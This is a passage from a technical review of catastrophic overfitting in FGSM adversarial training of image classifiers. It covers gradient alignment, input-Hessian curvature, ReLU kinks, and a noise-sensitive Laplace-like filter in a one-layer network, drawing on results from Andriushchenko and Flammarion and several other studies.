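The squared Frobenius norm $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the eigenvalues. Gradient alignment therefore depends on every eigenvalue of the Hessian, while the usual measure of curvature depends only on the largest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the same identity with standard Gaussian noise, for which the factor in front of $\|H\|_F^2$ is 1.

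If $H\eta$ is roughly perpendicular to the gradient $g$, the gradient alignment is about $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r$ is the length of $H\eta$ divided by that of $g$. An alignment of 0.95 corresponds to $r\approx0.33$, and an alignment of 0.05 to $r\approx20$. The two Hessians below show how the ranking can reverse when the gradient has length 0.5 and $\epsilon=8/255$.

| Eigenvalues of the Hessian | Largest | Frobenius norm | Typical length of Hη | Approximate alignment |
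|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 10, the rest zero | 10 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| 3,072 of 1 | 1 | 55.4 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The surface with a single eigenvalue of 10 is ten times as curved when measured by the largest eigenvalue, but much closer to linear when measured by gradient alignment. This difference is probably smaller in practice, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few eigenvalues were large in the networks they examined.

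The direction of $H\eta$ can make the measures differ further. Unless the gradient reverses completely, only the part of $H\eta$ perpendicular to the gradient changes the gradient's direction. After adversarial fine-tuning, the cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector was 0.90, so the perpendicular part of the eigenvector has only about 0.44 of its full length. Much of the largest eigenvalue then reflects a change in steepness, which does not harm FGSM.

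Gradient alignment is also an imperfect guide to FGSM. The cosine weights pixel values by the squares of their derivatives, whereas the FGSM gain adds up absolute values. For example, if a gradient has one component of 1 and 3,071 components of 0.001, and all the small components change sign at a nearby point, the cosine between the two gradients is still 0.994. But the small components supplied three quarters of the predicted gain, so at the new point a small step in the original FGSM direction lowers the loss. The cosine can also be low when the FGSM step is unchanged. Gradients of $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,1)$ have a cosine of 0.2 but the same signs, so they give the same step.

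### Kinks in ReLU networks

The quadratic model assumes a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not have. Within each of their linear regions, the logits (the class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities) have second derivatives of zero, at least at test time, when batch normalization uses fixed statistics. The Hessian of the cross-entropy therefore comes from the softmax alone:

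$$H=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixel values, and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. Qin and colleagues use this matrix to approximate the curvature of smooth networks. In a ReLU network, the matrix is the exact Hessian everywhere except at the borders between regions.

This Hessian approaches zero as the network becomes more confident. With two classes, the middle factor reduces to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.0099 at 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. The pointwise curvature can therefore be close to zero at a training image that the network classifies with near certainty, even if the surface bends sharply a short distance away.

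It also has no negative eigenvalues, because $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ is a covariance matrix. The loss is therefore convex within each linear region and never falls below its first-order prediction there. If FGSM raises the loss of a ReLU network by less than this prediction, its step must have crossed at least one border between regions, or kink. The Hessian at the clean image contains no information about these kinks.

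Finite differences can detect kinks in the loss. Suppose the loss rises with slope 1 up to a distance of 0.5 from the image and then falls with slope −1. The second derivative at the image is zero. A finite difference of the slope with $h=0.4$ also gives zero, but $h=0.6$ gives −3.3 and $h=1$ gives −2. The estimate depends on the step's length and whether it crosses the kink, so a curvature value for a ReLU network means little unless $h$ is known.

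Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give this as a reason for their finite step. Qin and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the ReLU with softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, a smooth function of nearly the same shape. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write that curvature is not defined for ReLU networks, though strictly it is undefined only at the kinks. Gradient alignment and linearization error need no second derivatives, and both can detect a kink between the points they compare.

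### The cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations

The FGSM–PGD cosine is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that the two attacks produce. If both perturbations are at corners of the cube, it equals $1-2q$, where $q$ is the share of pixel values that the attacks move in opposite directions, so a cosine of zero means the attacks disagree on half of the signs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report a very high correlation between this cosine and gradient alignment in all their experiments. They based their penalty on gradient alignment because computing it doesn't require an iterative attack.

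The FGSM–PGD cosine is partly circular as an explanation of the collapse. When PGD reaches a much higher loss than FGSM, the two perturbations must differ, so some disagreement between them is a consequence of the failure rather than a cause of it.

The circularity is only partial, because the cosine does not always track the gap in loss. FGSM and PGD may reach different corners that are equally harmful, which gives a low cosine even though FGSM has not failed. If FGSM overshoots, PGD may stop earlier on the same line, and the cosine is then one even though FGSM has failed. The cosine's usefulness also depends on PGD being a good reference, because if PGD fails too, the cosine compares two failed attacks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks with FGSM on ImageNet-100, a set of higher-resolution photographs, after adding an easily learned pattern for each class. After the collapse,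 neither FGSM nor PGD could find adversarial examples, but AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, could.

Explaining the failure of FGSM by a large linearization error at the FGSM point can be circular in the same way. The linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ at that point, so if the loss there is no higher than at the clean image, the linearization error is at least $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. The worst-case error $\gamma$ must be at least as large. Gradient alignment need not fall when FGSM fails, because it is computed at random points and doesn't depend on the outcome of an attack. It could stay close to one, as the gradient with one dominant component shows, so experiments are needed to determine whether it falls at the collapse.

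## Gradient alignment in deep networks before and after the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out whether gradient alignment falls at the collapse. They trained one on clean images, one on FGSM examples and one on ten-step PGD examples, with $\epsilon=8/255$ for both attacks. Throughout training, they recorded accuracy and loss under FGSM and PGD, as well as gradient alignment and the FGSM–PGD cosine. They took all measurements on test images, so the results don't merely reflect the networks' behavior on images they have memorized.

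### From aligned to nearly perpendicular gradients

Gradient alignment was a cosine of 0.85 (about 32 degrees) in the untrained network and 0.95 (about 18 degrees) just before the FGSM network collapsed. By this measure, the loss was closer to linear after more than twenty epochs of FGSM training than at the start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the early success of FGSM training to the standard random initialization, because it gives the network well-aligned gradients from the first update.

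The losses are also evidence that FGSM worked well at this stage. Until the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss. This ratio slightly understates the difference between the attacks, because both averages include the loss on the clean images. If the clean loss were 0.6 and the FGSM loss 1.5, for instance, a ratio of 1.05 would put the PGD loss at 1.575, and PGD would have raised the loss by 8% more than FGSM did. That is still a small advantage for an attack that needs much more computation. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) similarly reports that single-step and multi-step attacks raise the loss by similar amounts early in training, but that the single-step attack later no longer maximizes it.

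Around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The gradient at a random point in the perturbation ball was then nearly perpendicular to the gradient at the clean image, at about 87 degrees. The FGSM–PGD cosine dropped in the same way. In the same epoch, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain changes this large.

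Under PGD training, alignment declined gradually over the epochs. PGD training in this setting ends with about 50% accuracy against a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random starts, so a network can lose some local linearity and remain robust. Ordinary training on clean images reached 94.03% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under the same attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the FGSM network's drop in alignment to the known tendency of gradient descent, in ordinary training, to learn simple functions before more complex ones. The analogy makes growing non-linearity unsurprising, but it does not explain why the change takes only one epoch.

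The loss is probably not flat enough to make low alignment harmless, judging by measurements of the gradient's length. Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, studied a ResNet-18 that collapsed under FGSM training with a random start, also at $\epsilon=8/255$. The squared length of its input gradients peaked at about 35 times its earlier value, which means the gradients became about six times as long.

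Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also saw gradient length grow suddenly under plain FGSM training. They then used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly linearizes the classifier to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. After the collapse, DeepFool needed more iterations, which indicates a less linear decision boundary, and it found much smaller perturbations. The decision boundary was therefore closer to the clean images than before.

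### Why a jump in FGSM accuracy is a warning

In the collapsed network, PGD found a successful perturbation for every image tested, including those on which FGSM failed. The 86.7% therefore measures how often FGSM failed to find a perturbation that existed.

The level of FGSM accuracy is suspicious even without a PGD test. The table compares networks from *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) with two from Kim and colleagues. All are ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$, and the PGD column gives accuracy under a 50-step attack run from each of ten random starts. TRADES is a multi-step method that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change within the $\epsilon$-ball.

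| Training | Source | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | Li and Yu | 78.0% | 50.1% | 43.9% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Kim and colleagues | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | Li and Yu | 81.0% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| FGSM with a random start, 30 epochs | Li and Yu | 78.0% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| FGSM, 80 epochs | Li and Yu | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start, 200 epochs | Kim and colleagues | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% |

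FGSM lowers accuracy by 26 to 33 points in the four robust networks. It lowers accuracy by 10 points in one of the two collapsed networks and raises it in the other. Clean accuracy doesn't help detect the collapse, because the collapsed networks do at least as well on clean images as the robust ones. Someone tracking only clean and FGSM accuracy would probably pick a collapsed network as the best of the six.

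Kim and colleagues took the network that did better under FGSM than on clean images and applied FGSM only to images it already classified correctly. Accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.5% on clean images, so the attack broke almost no correct predictions. The gain of about 11 points when FGSM was applied to all images came from images that the network got wrong until they were perturbed. One likely reason is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, which the network can learn to exploit during training. The effect was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with more classes, where accuracy was 26.2% on clean images, 49.0% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

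### The loss along the FGSM direction

Gradient alignment does not show where along the FGSM path the attack goes wrong, but Kim and colleagues' plots of the loss along that path do. Before the collapse, the network in their example classified the image correctly all the way to the full step. As the collapse began, the network started to misclassify the image partway along the path, while still classifying it correctly at the full step. The misclassified stretch widened with further training. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports a similar shape in a network deliberately made to collapse by lengthening the training step to 14/255, with the highest loss in the middle of the allowed range of perturbations.

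To measure how common this is, Kim and colleagues took the set $S$ of images that the network classifies correctly both when clean and after the full FGSM step. They then computed the share of $S$ for which some shorter step in the same direction succeeds:

$$d=\frac{\big|\{x\in S:\ f(x+k\,\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})\ne y\ \text{for some}\ 0<k<1\}\big|}{|S|}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class. They call this share distortion and estimate it by testing 100 points along each path. Distortion was zero throughout training with two-step PGD and with TRADES. In FGSM training with a random start, it first appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy against seven-step PGD attacks fell sharply.

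This network then recovered, which is rare. Distortion disappeared from about epoch 45 to epoch 72, and accuracy under PGD returned immediately. After that the network collapsed again and did not recover. Distortion therefore rose, fell and rose again in step with the loss of robustness. This is stronger evidence of an association than a single collapse would be, because many quantities drift in one direction during training and would coincide with one collapse by chance.

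Kim and colleagues also measured non-linearity with a signed version of the linearization error at the FGSM point:

$$\big[\ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})-\ell(x)\big]-\epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The linearization error at the FGSM point, averaged over all 50,000 training images, became negative at the collapse, so the loss there was lower than the gradient predicted. This fits the plots, but it is weaker evidence than gradient alignment, because explaining the attack's failure by a linearization error at the FGSM point is partly circular.

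Multi-step attacks also found weak points away from the corners of the ball. In Kim and colleagues' run, the average size of the PGD perturbations fell at the collapse. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a separate 30-epoch FGSM run that also began to collapse at about epoch 23. The paper monitors the network with a Frank–Wolfe attack, which at each step moves part of the way toward the corner selected by the current gradient signs. If the signs change between steps, the perturbation ends up between corners and is shorter than one that stays at a single corner. These perturbations shortened as accuracy under PGD fell. Even a two-step version of the attack detected the change, although its success rate was only 16%.

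The direction of the FGSM step seems to contribute to catastrophic overfitting, although Kim and colleagues blame only its fixed length. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 measurements, the FGSM–PGD cosine fell sharply. Overshooting alone would have left it close to one, so PGD must have found its perturbations in other directions. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's batch-by-batch run, the whole FGSM direction became harmless before shorter steps began to do more damage, which also suggests that length isn't the only problem.

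A collapse can occur without a peak in the loss partway along the path. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network with a single step of DeepFool, which sets the step length for each image by using the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. Accuracy under PGD began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero at about epoch 65. Longer steps were still more harmful than shorter ones, but DeepFool's steps had become too short to be effective. Growing gradients probably contributed, because a steeper gradient reduces the estimated distance to the boundary. Like FGSM, DeepFool failed because it relied on a single linear approximation, but it did not overshoot as FGSM did.

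### Runs without a collapse

If a sudden loss of alignment goes with the collapse, FGSM training that does not collapse should show no such drop. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-50, a deeper network, on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, using plain FGSM at $\epsilon=2/255$ and $4/255$. Alignment declined gradually, much as it had under PGD training on CIFAR-10, and neither network collapsed. Robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten starts was 42.1% at $2/255$ and 30.6% at $4/255$. Adding a penalty for low gradient alignment changed these figures by less than one point, as expected if the penalty helps mainly by preventing a collapse.

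These runs also show that a long perturbation is not enough to cause the collapse. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a full sign step at $\epsilon=4/255$ has an L2 length of about 6.1, 3.5 times that of the CIFAR-10 step at $8/255$. Training with such a step can still avoid the collapse if the curvature is low enough.

The ImageNet evidence is limited, however. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the runs with different random seeds because of the computation required. FGSM training is also stable at small $\epsilon$ on CIFAR-10. At $\epsilon = 6/255$, FGSM training with a random start did collapse on ImageNet, and gradient alignment dropped at the same time.

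### What changes first within an epoch

The association between non-linearity and collapse appears in more than one network and with more than one measure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same simultaneous drop in alignment and PGD accuracy in a network with a single convolutional layer. Li and Yu tracked the linearization error at the FGSM point, averaged over the training set, and saw it jump as PGD accuracy collapsed, while it remained negligible with TRADES training. Their measure is partly circular in the same way as Kim and colleagues' signed version, so the ResNet-18 alignment curves are better evidence that the loss surface itself changed.

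The curves also fit the proposed mechanism, since FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD while the gradients were aligned and failed when they were not. But measurements taken once per epoch cannot establish which change came first. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's runs, one epoch on CIFAR-10 contains 196 weight updates, which is enough for a feedback loop between a weakening attack and an increasingly curved loss surface to start and finish between two measurements, whichever of the two began it.

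Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe the changes at epoch 23 as "intertwined events", and the timing supports no stronger claim. Elsewhere in the paper they go further and call local non-linearity the main reason that FGSM training fails. This plausibly explains why the single step misses the worst perturbation, but it doesn't explain what made the loss non-linear. Answering that requires measurements between epochs and experiments that change one suspected cause at a time.

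## The collapse in a network with one convolutional layer

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, too many to inspect one by one for the source of the non-linearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore looked for the collapse in a small network with four convolutional filters. Each filter has 27 weights, a 3 by 3 grid for each of the three colour channels. It slides across the image, multiplies its weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A bias shifts each sum, and a ReLU replaces negative results with zero. One linear layer then computes the class scores as weighted sums of the ReLU outputs.

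The convolutional layer has 112 parameters, including biases. The linear layer has many more because the network has no pooling step to merge neighbouring outputs, so each filter has a separate outgoing weight for every position in the image and every class.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained this network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at $\epsilon=10/255$, slightly more than the $8/255$ they used for ResNet-18. It collapsed around epoch 6, when PGD accuracy and gradient alignment dropped together, as they did in ResNet-18. The average PGD loss grew by an order of magnitude while the FGSM loss decreased. A loss that high means the network assigned almost no probability to the correct class on PGD examples, rather than merely becoming unsure about them.

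### A filter that responds to noise

After the collapse, one of the four filters, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion call $w_4$, was a variant of the Laplace filter, a standard edge detector. Girod (2013), in *Edge Detection*, gives two common 3 by 3 versions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-4&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&-8&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both compare a pixel with its neighbours. The weights sum to zero, so the output is zero where the brightness is constant. It is also zero where the brightness changes at a constant rate, and nonzero only where that rate changes, as at an edge. The filter approximates a second derivative, which is why it is very sensitive to noise, according to an image-processing reference from the University of Edinburgh.

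How much noise comes through is easy to calculate. If every pixel value receives independent noise, uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the variance of the filter's output increases by

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\,\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The amount of noise the filter lets through depends on the length of the weight vector $w$ but not on its pattern, so a blurring filter of the same length would let through exactly as much. The Laplace filter is unusual because its response to the image itself is very small.

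When applied to a single colour channel, the first version above has a squared length of 20, so at $\epsilon=10/255$ the noise in its output has a standard deviation of 0.10. On a smooth patch whose centre is 0.01 brighter than the four pixels next to it, the filter outputs $-0.04$, which is less than half that standard deviation in size. A blurring filter with nine equal weights and the same length outputs 6.7 on a patch of medium brightness, 66 times the standard deviation of the noise.

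The trained network behaved similarly. Adding uniform noise of up to $10/255$ to an image changed the output of $w_4$ dramatically but barely affected the outputs of the other three filters. The filter $w_4$ resembled a Laplace filter most clearly in the red and green channels.

From the collapse to the end of training, $w_4$ kept its direction but grew much longer, and its outgoing weights also grew greatly. The other filters did not grow in this way. Judging by the colour scales in the filter plots, the largest green-channel weights of $w_4$ rose from about 0.2 at epoch 6 to about 1.2 at epoch 30, while those of an ordinary filter, $w_1$, shrank slightly. Most of the growth came after the network had lost its robustness, so it cannot have caused the collapse. It may result from the feedback loop in which a failing attack leads training to make the network more non-linear.

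Andriushchenko and Flammarion then set the weights of $w_4$ to zero in the collapsed network, so that the filter's output no longer depended on the image. Gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. That is, the angle between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the ball fell from 85 to 45 degrees.

The paper gives two values for the alignment after the collapse. It reports 0.08 when describing the removal experiment, but 0.12 in the appendix and in a later passage that compares trained networks with randomly initialized ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not explain the difference, though they may have measured at different epochs. The gradients are almost perpendicular at either value.

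This small network was still training successfully with FGSM at an alignment of 0.71, while ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.95 just before it collapsed. No single level of alignment seems to separate networks that have collapsed from those that haven't.

### Alignment with a single filter

Why noise in one filter's output should turn the gradient is clearest in a network with only that filter. Divide the image into $k$ patches $z_1,\dots,z_k$ that don't overlap, and let the network have a single output:

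$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\,\max\{w\cdot z_i+b,\,0\}+c$$

Here $w$ is the filter, $b$ its bias, $u_i$ the outgoing weight for patch $i$, and $c$ a constant. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the filter is on at patch $i$ ($w\cdot z_i+b\ge0$) and 0 if it is off. Small changes to patch $i$ affect the output only when the filter is on, and then through the term $u_i\,w\cdot z_i$, so the part of the gradient for patch $i$ is $u_ia_iw$.

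After noise is present, the filter may be on at different patches. Writing $a_i'$ for the new indicators, the corresponding part of the gradient becomes $u_ia_i'w$. The dot product of the two gradients is $\|w\|_2^2\sum_i u_i^2a_ia_i'$. Since $a_i^2=a_i$, the squared lengths are $\|w\|_2^2\sum_i u_i^2a_i$ and $\|w\|_2^2\sum_i u_i^2a_i'$. The length of the filter cancels, which leaves

$$\cos\big(\nabla_xf(x),\,\nabla_xf(x+\eta)\big)=\frac{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i\,a_i'}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i}\;\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i'}} .$$

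For a classifier with two classes and a single output, the loss gradient is this gradient multiplied by a number whose sign depends only on the label. The cosine is then the same for the loss. If all the outgoing weights are also equal, the formula reduces to counting patches:

$$\frac{\text{patches on both times}}{\sqrt{\text{patches on before}\times\text{patches on after}}}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has room for about 100 separate patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The table shows the formula's values for several combinations.

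| On before noise | On after noise | On both times | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 48 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 49 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 49 | 2 | 0.14 |

Noise hardly changes the pattern of patches where an ordinary filter is on. With 50 patches on before the noise, 49 after it and 48 in common, the alignment is $48/\sqrt{50\times49}=0.97$. With only 4 on before, 49 after and 2 in common, the alignment is $2/\sqrt{4\times49}=0.14$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe $w_4$ similarly, as off at most positions in the clean image and turned on by noise at nearly half of them.

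The alignment is low mainly because the number of active patches rises so much. Even if all four original patches had stayed active, the alignment could not have exceeded $4/14=0.29$. If a filter is active on half the patches and noise completely randomizes which ones are active, the alignment falls less, to 0.50, because half of the original 50 stay active by chance. A very low value requires a filter that is inactive on most patches of the clean image and that small noise can easily activate.

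A Laplace filter with a slightly negative bias meets both conditions. On a flat patch, its output before the ReLU equals the bias, say $-0.01$, so the ReLU outputs zero. In the one-channel example above, noise of up to $10/255$ makes the ReLU's output positive at about 47% of such patches. The blurring filter would be as sensitive only if its bias almost exactly cancelled its large response to brightness, and a bias that did so at one brightness would fail at others.

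Multiplying a filter and its bias by the same positive number leaves every patch on or off as before, and the filter's length cancels, so this scaling would not change the alignment in a single-filter network. In the four-filter network, the growth of $w_4$ matters because it gives $w_4$ a larger share of the whole gradient.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose the other filters supply a gradient of length 1 that noise does not change. Let $w_4$ add a perpendicular part of length $s$ at the clean image, with 4, 49 and 2 active patches as before. Noise then increases the length of this part to $3.5s$, and the alignment of the total gradient is

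$$\frac{1+0.5\,s^2}{\sqrt{(1+s^2)(1+12.25\,s^2)}} .$$

This is 0.94 for $s=0.1$, 0.29 for $s=1$ and 0.14 for $s=10$. The filter's direction stays fixed in this calculation. Its sensitivity to noise comes to dominate the gradient of the whole network simply because the filter or its outgoing weights grow.

The formula simplifies the real network. With ten classes, the outgoing weights in the gradient of the loss depend on the predicted probabilities, which noise can also change. Convolutional filters usually overlap as they slide across the image, so neighbouring patches share pixels and their contributions to the gradient mix. The basic mechanism still holds in both cases, because a ReLU contributes to the gradient only when it is on.

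### How an inactive filter can defeat FGSM

Gradient alignment is measured with random noise, but the FGSM perturbation is not random. The filter can therefore account for the collapse only if it makes FGSM fail as well as changing the direction of the gradient. A filter that is inactive on the clean image could plausibly do both.

When $w_4$ is off at a patch, it contributes nothing to the input gradient there. FGSM therefore sets the signs of the pixel changes according to the other filters, and its linear approximation treats $w_4$ as staying off. But the step is large enough to turn the filter on. For the first Laplace kernel, a perturbation whose signs match those of the weights raises the weighted sum by $8\epsilon$, or 0.31 at $\epsilon=10/255$, which is far more than needed to overcome a bias of $-0.01$. The filter's output then passes through the outgoing weights and shifts the class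 scores by an amount that the linear approximation does not include.

If these weights favour the correct class wherever FGSM activates the filter, the loss at the end of the step falls. Training would then reinforce these weights, because it uses only FGSM examples. Increasing the filter's norm and the outgoing weights would strengthen the response and lower the training loss further, which would explain why $w_4$ grows after the collapse.

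PGD would not fail in the same way, because it recomputes the gradient after each small step. After the first step, $w_4$ is on at some patches and contributes to the gradient there. The next steps can turn it off where it favours the correct class and increase its output where it favours a wrong one. With large outgoing weights, that increase could raise the loss a great deal, which would be consistent with the tenfold growth of the PGD loss.

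This account fits the measurements, but the experiment does not test it directly. A direct test would require recording, for individual images, where FGSM turns $w_4$ on and which class the filter then supports. It would also help to measure FGSM accuracy before and after removing $w_4$, since accuracy should fall if the filter was responsible for the high value.

### Why the gradients start out aligned

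FGSM training worked for the first few epochs, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove a lemma that helps to explain why. It concerns a network with one convolutional layer at initialization, before any training. The lemma assumes that

- the pixel values in each patch $z$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1;
- the filter weights and the outgoing weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero;
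- all filter biases are zero;
- the number of patches $k$ and the number of filters $m$ both go to infinity.

Under these conditions, for uniform noise $\eta$ in the perturbation ball,

$$\lim_{k,m\to\infty}\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\;\ge\;\max\left\{1-\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}_{w,z}\!\left[e^{-\frac{(w\cdot z)^2}{\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2}}\right]^{1/2},\;0.5\right\}.$$

The 0.5 follows from symmetry. Because the outgoing weights are independent with mean zero, terms that pair two different filters average out, leaving only those that pair a filter with itself. Each filter is on for half of the patches, with or without noise, since $w\cdot z$ is as likely to be positive as negative. The alignment is therefore the probability that a filter that is on stays on after noise is added. Noise is as likely to raise $w\cdot z$ as to lower it, and only lowering it can turn the filter off,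 so this probability is at least one half however large $\epsilon$ is.

For small $\epsilon$ the alignment is much higher, and the Gaussian weights make it possible to calculate it directly. A random Gaussian filter gives outputs of opposite signs for two patches with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them in radians. The alignment in the limit is therefore

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta]}{\pi},$$

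with $\theta$ now the angle between a patch and its noisy version. For patches of 27 values and $\epsilon=10/255$, this angle is about 0.039 radians, or 2.2 degrees, and the alignment is about 0.99. The first expression in the lemma gives only about 0.7 here, because the proof uses generous inequalities. In simulations with 100 patches and four filters, close to the size of the trained network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found alignments between 0.7 and 1 for every $\epsilon$ up to 0.1. The values varied noticeably from one draw of the weights to another, and less so in larger networks.

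These results support the view that FGSM training starts well because of the random initialization, but they cover only networks with one convolutional layer. For deep networks the evidence is empirical, such as the alignment of 0.85 in the untrained ResNet-18.

The lemma no longer applies once training begins, because the first update makes the weights depend on the data and on one another and moves the biases away from zero. The proof doesn't limit how quickly or how far the alignment may then fall. The lower bound of 0.5 depends most on the assumption of symmetry between on and off. The Laplace filter, for example, is on at only 4% of the patches, which breaks this symmetry, so the bound no longer holds.

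The alignment is 0.12 after the collapse, so the weights no longer satisfy the assumptions. But this is weak evidence about the cause of the collapse, because every trained network violates those assumptions, including networks that are trained on PGD examples and never collapse.

### From one filter to deep networks

The four-filter experiment rules out explanations that depend on many layers. This network has no residual connections (shortcuts between layers) and no batch normalization, yet it collapses in the same pattern as ResNet-18. Removing a single filter restored most of the gradient alignment, so the local non-linearity doesn't have to be spread across the network.

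The reported rise in alignment does not show that removing the filter also restored robustness, since a linear classifier has perfect alignment and can still be easy to attack. Robustness is also doubtful in this network because the linear layer learned its weights while $w_4$ was present, and $w_1$ had shrunk by the end of training. Removing the dominant filter might leave a smoother classifier that PGD defeats just as easily, but now with perturbations in the same direction as FGSM's.

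Removing $w_4$ does not show what started the collapse either. The alignment would have risen in the same way whether $w_4$ started the collapse or something else weakened FGSM first and $w_4$ then grew because it lowered the FGSM loss. Holding $w_4$ at zero from the start of training would be more informative. If another filter took on the same role and the network still collapsed, the particular filter would matter less than whatever in FGSM training favours such filters.

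It is also unclear how far the finding extends. Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks and could not identify any. Deep networks can produce the same effect in many more ways. For instance, later layers can combine several mildly sensitive filters into a very sensitive feature, so no single filter looks unusual.

Later studies found small groups of weights that strongly affected FGSM accuracy, but removing them did little for robustness by itself. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, looked for such weights because of the Laplace filter. Pruning one first-layer channel of a collapsed ResNet-18 cut its FGSM accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0%, but its PGD accuracy stayed near zero until they trained the network further. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis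 of Catastrophic Overfitting*, removed the largest 10% of the weights in the early layers of a network that had collapsed at $\epsilon=16/255$, and its PGD accuracy rose to only 2.65%.

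## Curvature of the loss during training

Researchers can measure curvature in a network of any depth without first finding the weights that cause it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked it while training a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, with either FGSM or ten-step PGD. They measured it as the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 training images.

They estimated the eigenvalue by comparing gradients at two points on opposite sides of the image, each 0.1 away from it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this distance is about 6% of the length of a full FGSM step at $\epsilon=8/255$. The measurement therefore describes only the immediate surroundings of each image and can miss a kink further out.

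### A shared rise, then an explosion under FGSM

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images at $\epsilon=8/255$, curvature rose at very similar rates under FGSM and PGD training during the first epochs. It then levelled off under PGD training, but under FGSM training it rose very sharply when catastrophic overfitting began, at the same time as accuracy on the FGSM training examples jumped.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw the same two phases on a version of CIFAR-10 modified so that every image contains a faint pattern identifying its class. They used $\epsilon=6/255$, at which FGSM training collapses on the modified images but not on the originals. Curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training, then stabilized under PGD soon after epoch 8. The FGSM network collapsed at about epoch 8, and its curvature ended about 100 times as high as the PGD network's.

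A network that stays robust goes through the same early rise in curvature, so the rise alone is not a sign of collapse. Curvature and gradient alignment can increase together if the gradient lengthens faster than the curvature grows, because alignment depends on the change in the gradient relative to its length. The rise in curvature can therefore be consistent with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that alignment improved from 0.85 to 0.95 before the collapse, despite the apparent conflict.

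Longer input gradients could also account for part of the hundredfold difference. In the run that Kim and colleagues studied, the gradients became up to six times as long at the collapse. If the same happened here, curvature relative to gradient length would still be about 17 times as high under FGSM. The difference may also vary greatly between images, which an average doesn't show. If 99 images had the same curvature in both networks and the last had 9,900 times as much in the FGSM network, the averages would still differ by a factor of 100.

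After the collapse, even an exact Hessian at the clean image could not describe the loss along the whole FGSM path. In the collapsed network that Teymourian and colleagues examined, accuracy was low for an FGSM step of $2/255$ and high for one of $6/255$, but the reverse held for backward steps along the same line. If the loss of a single image follows the same pattern, it is high, low, high and low again from the furthest backward step to the furthest forward one. A quadratic can change direction only once, so a Taylor expansion needs at least a third-order term to reproduce this shape.

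### Which changes first

The curves recorded by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues do not show whether curvature exploded before FGSM failed or afterwards. Teymourian and colleagues looked more closely, by following individual weight updates. They computed the cosine between the gradient that the attack uses and the gradient at the perturbed image. It costs almost nothing to compute, because the pass that updates the weights can also supply the second gradient. For a short step of length $\alpha$ in direction $v$, they show that

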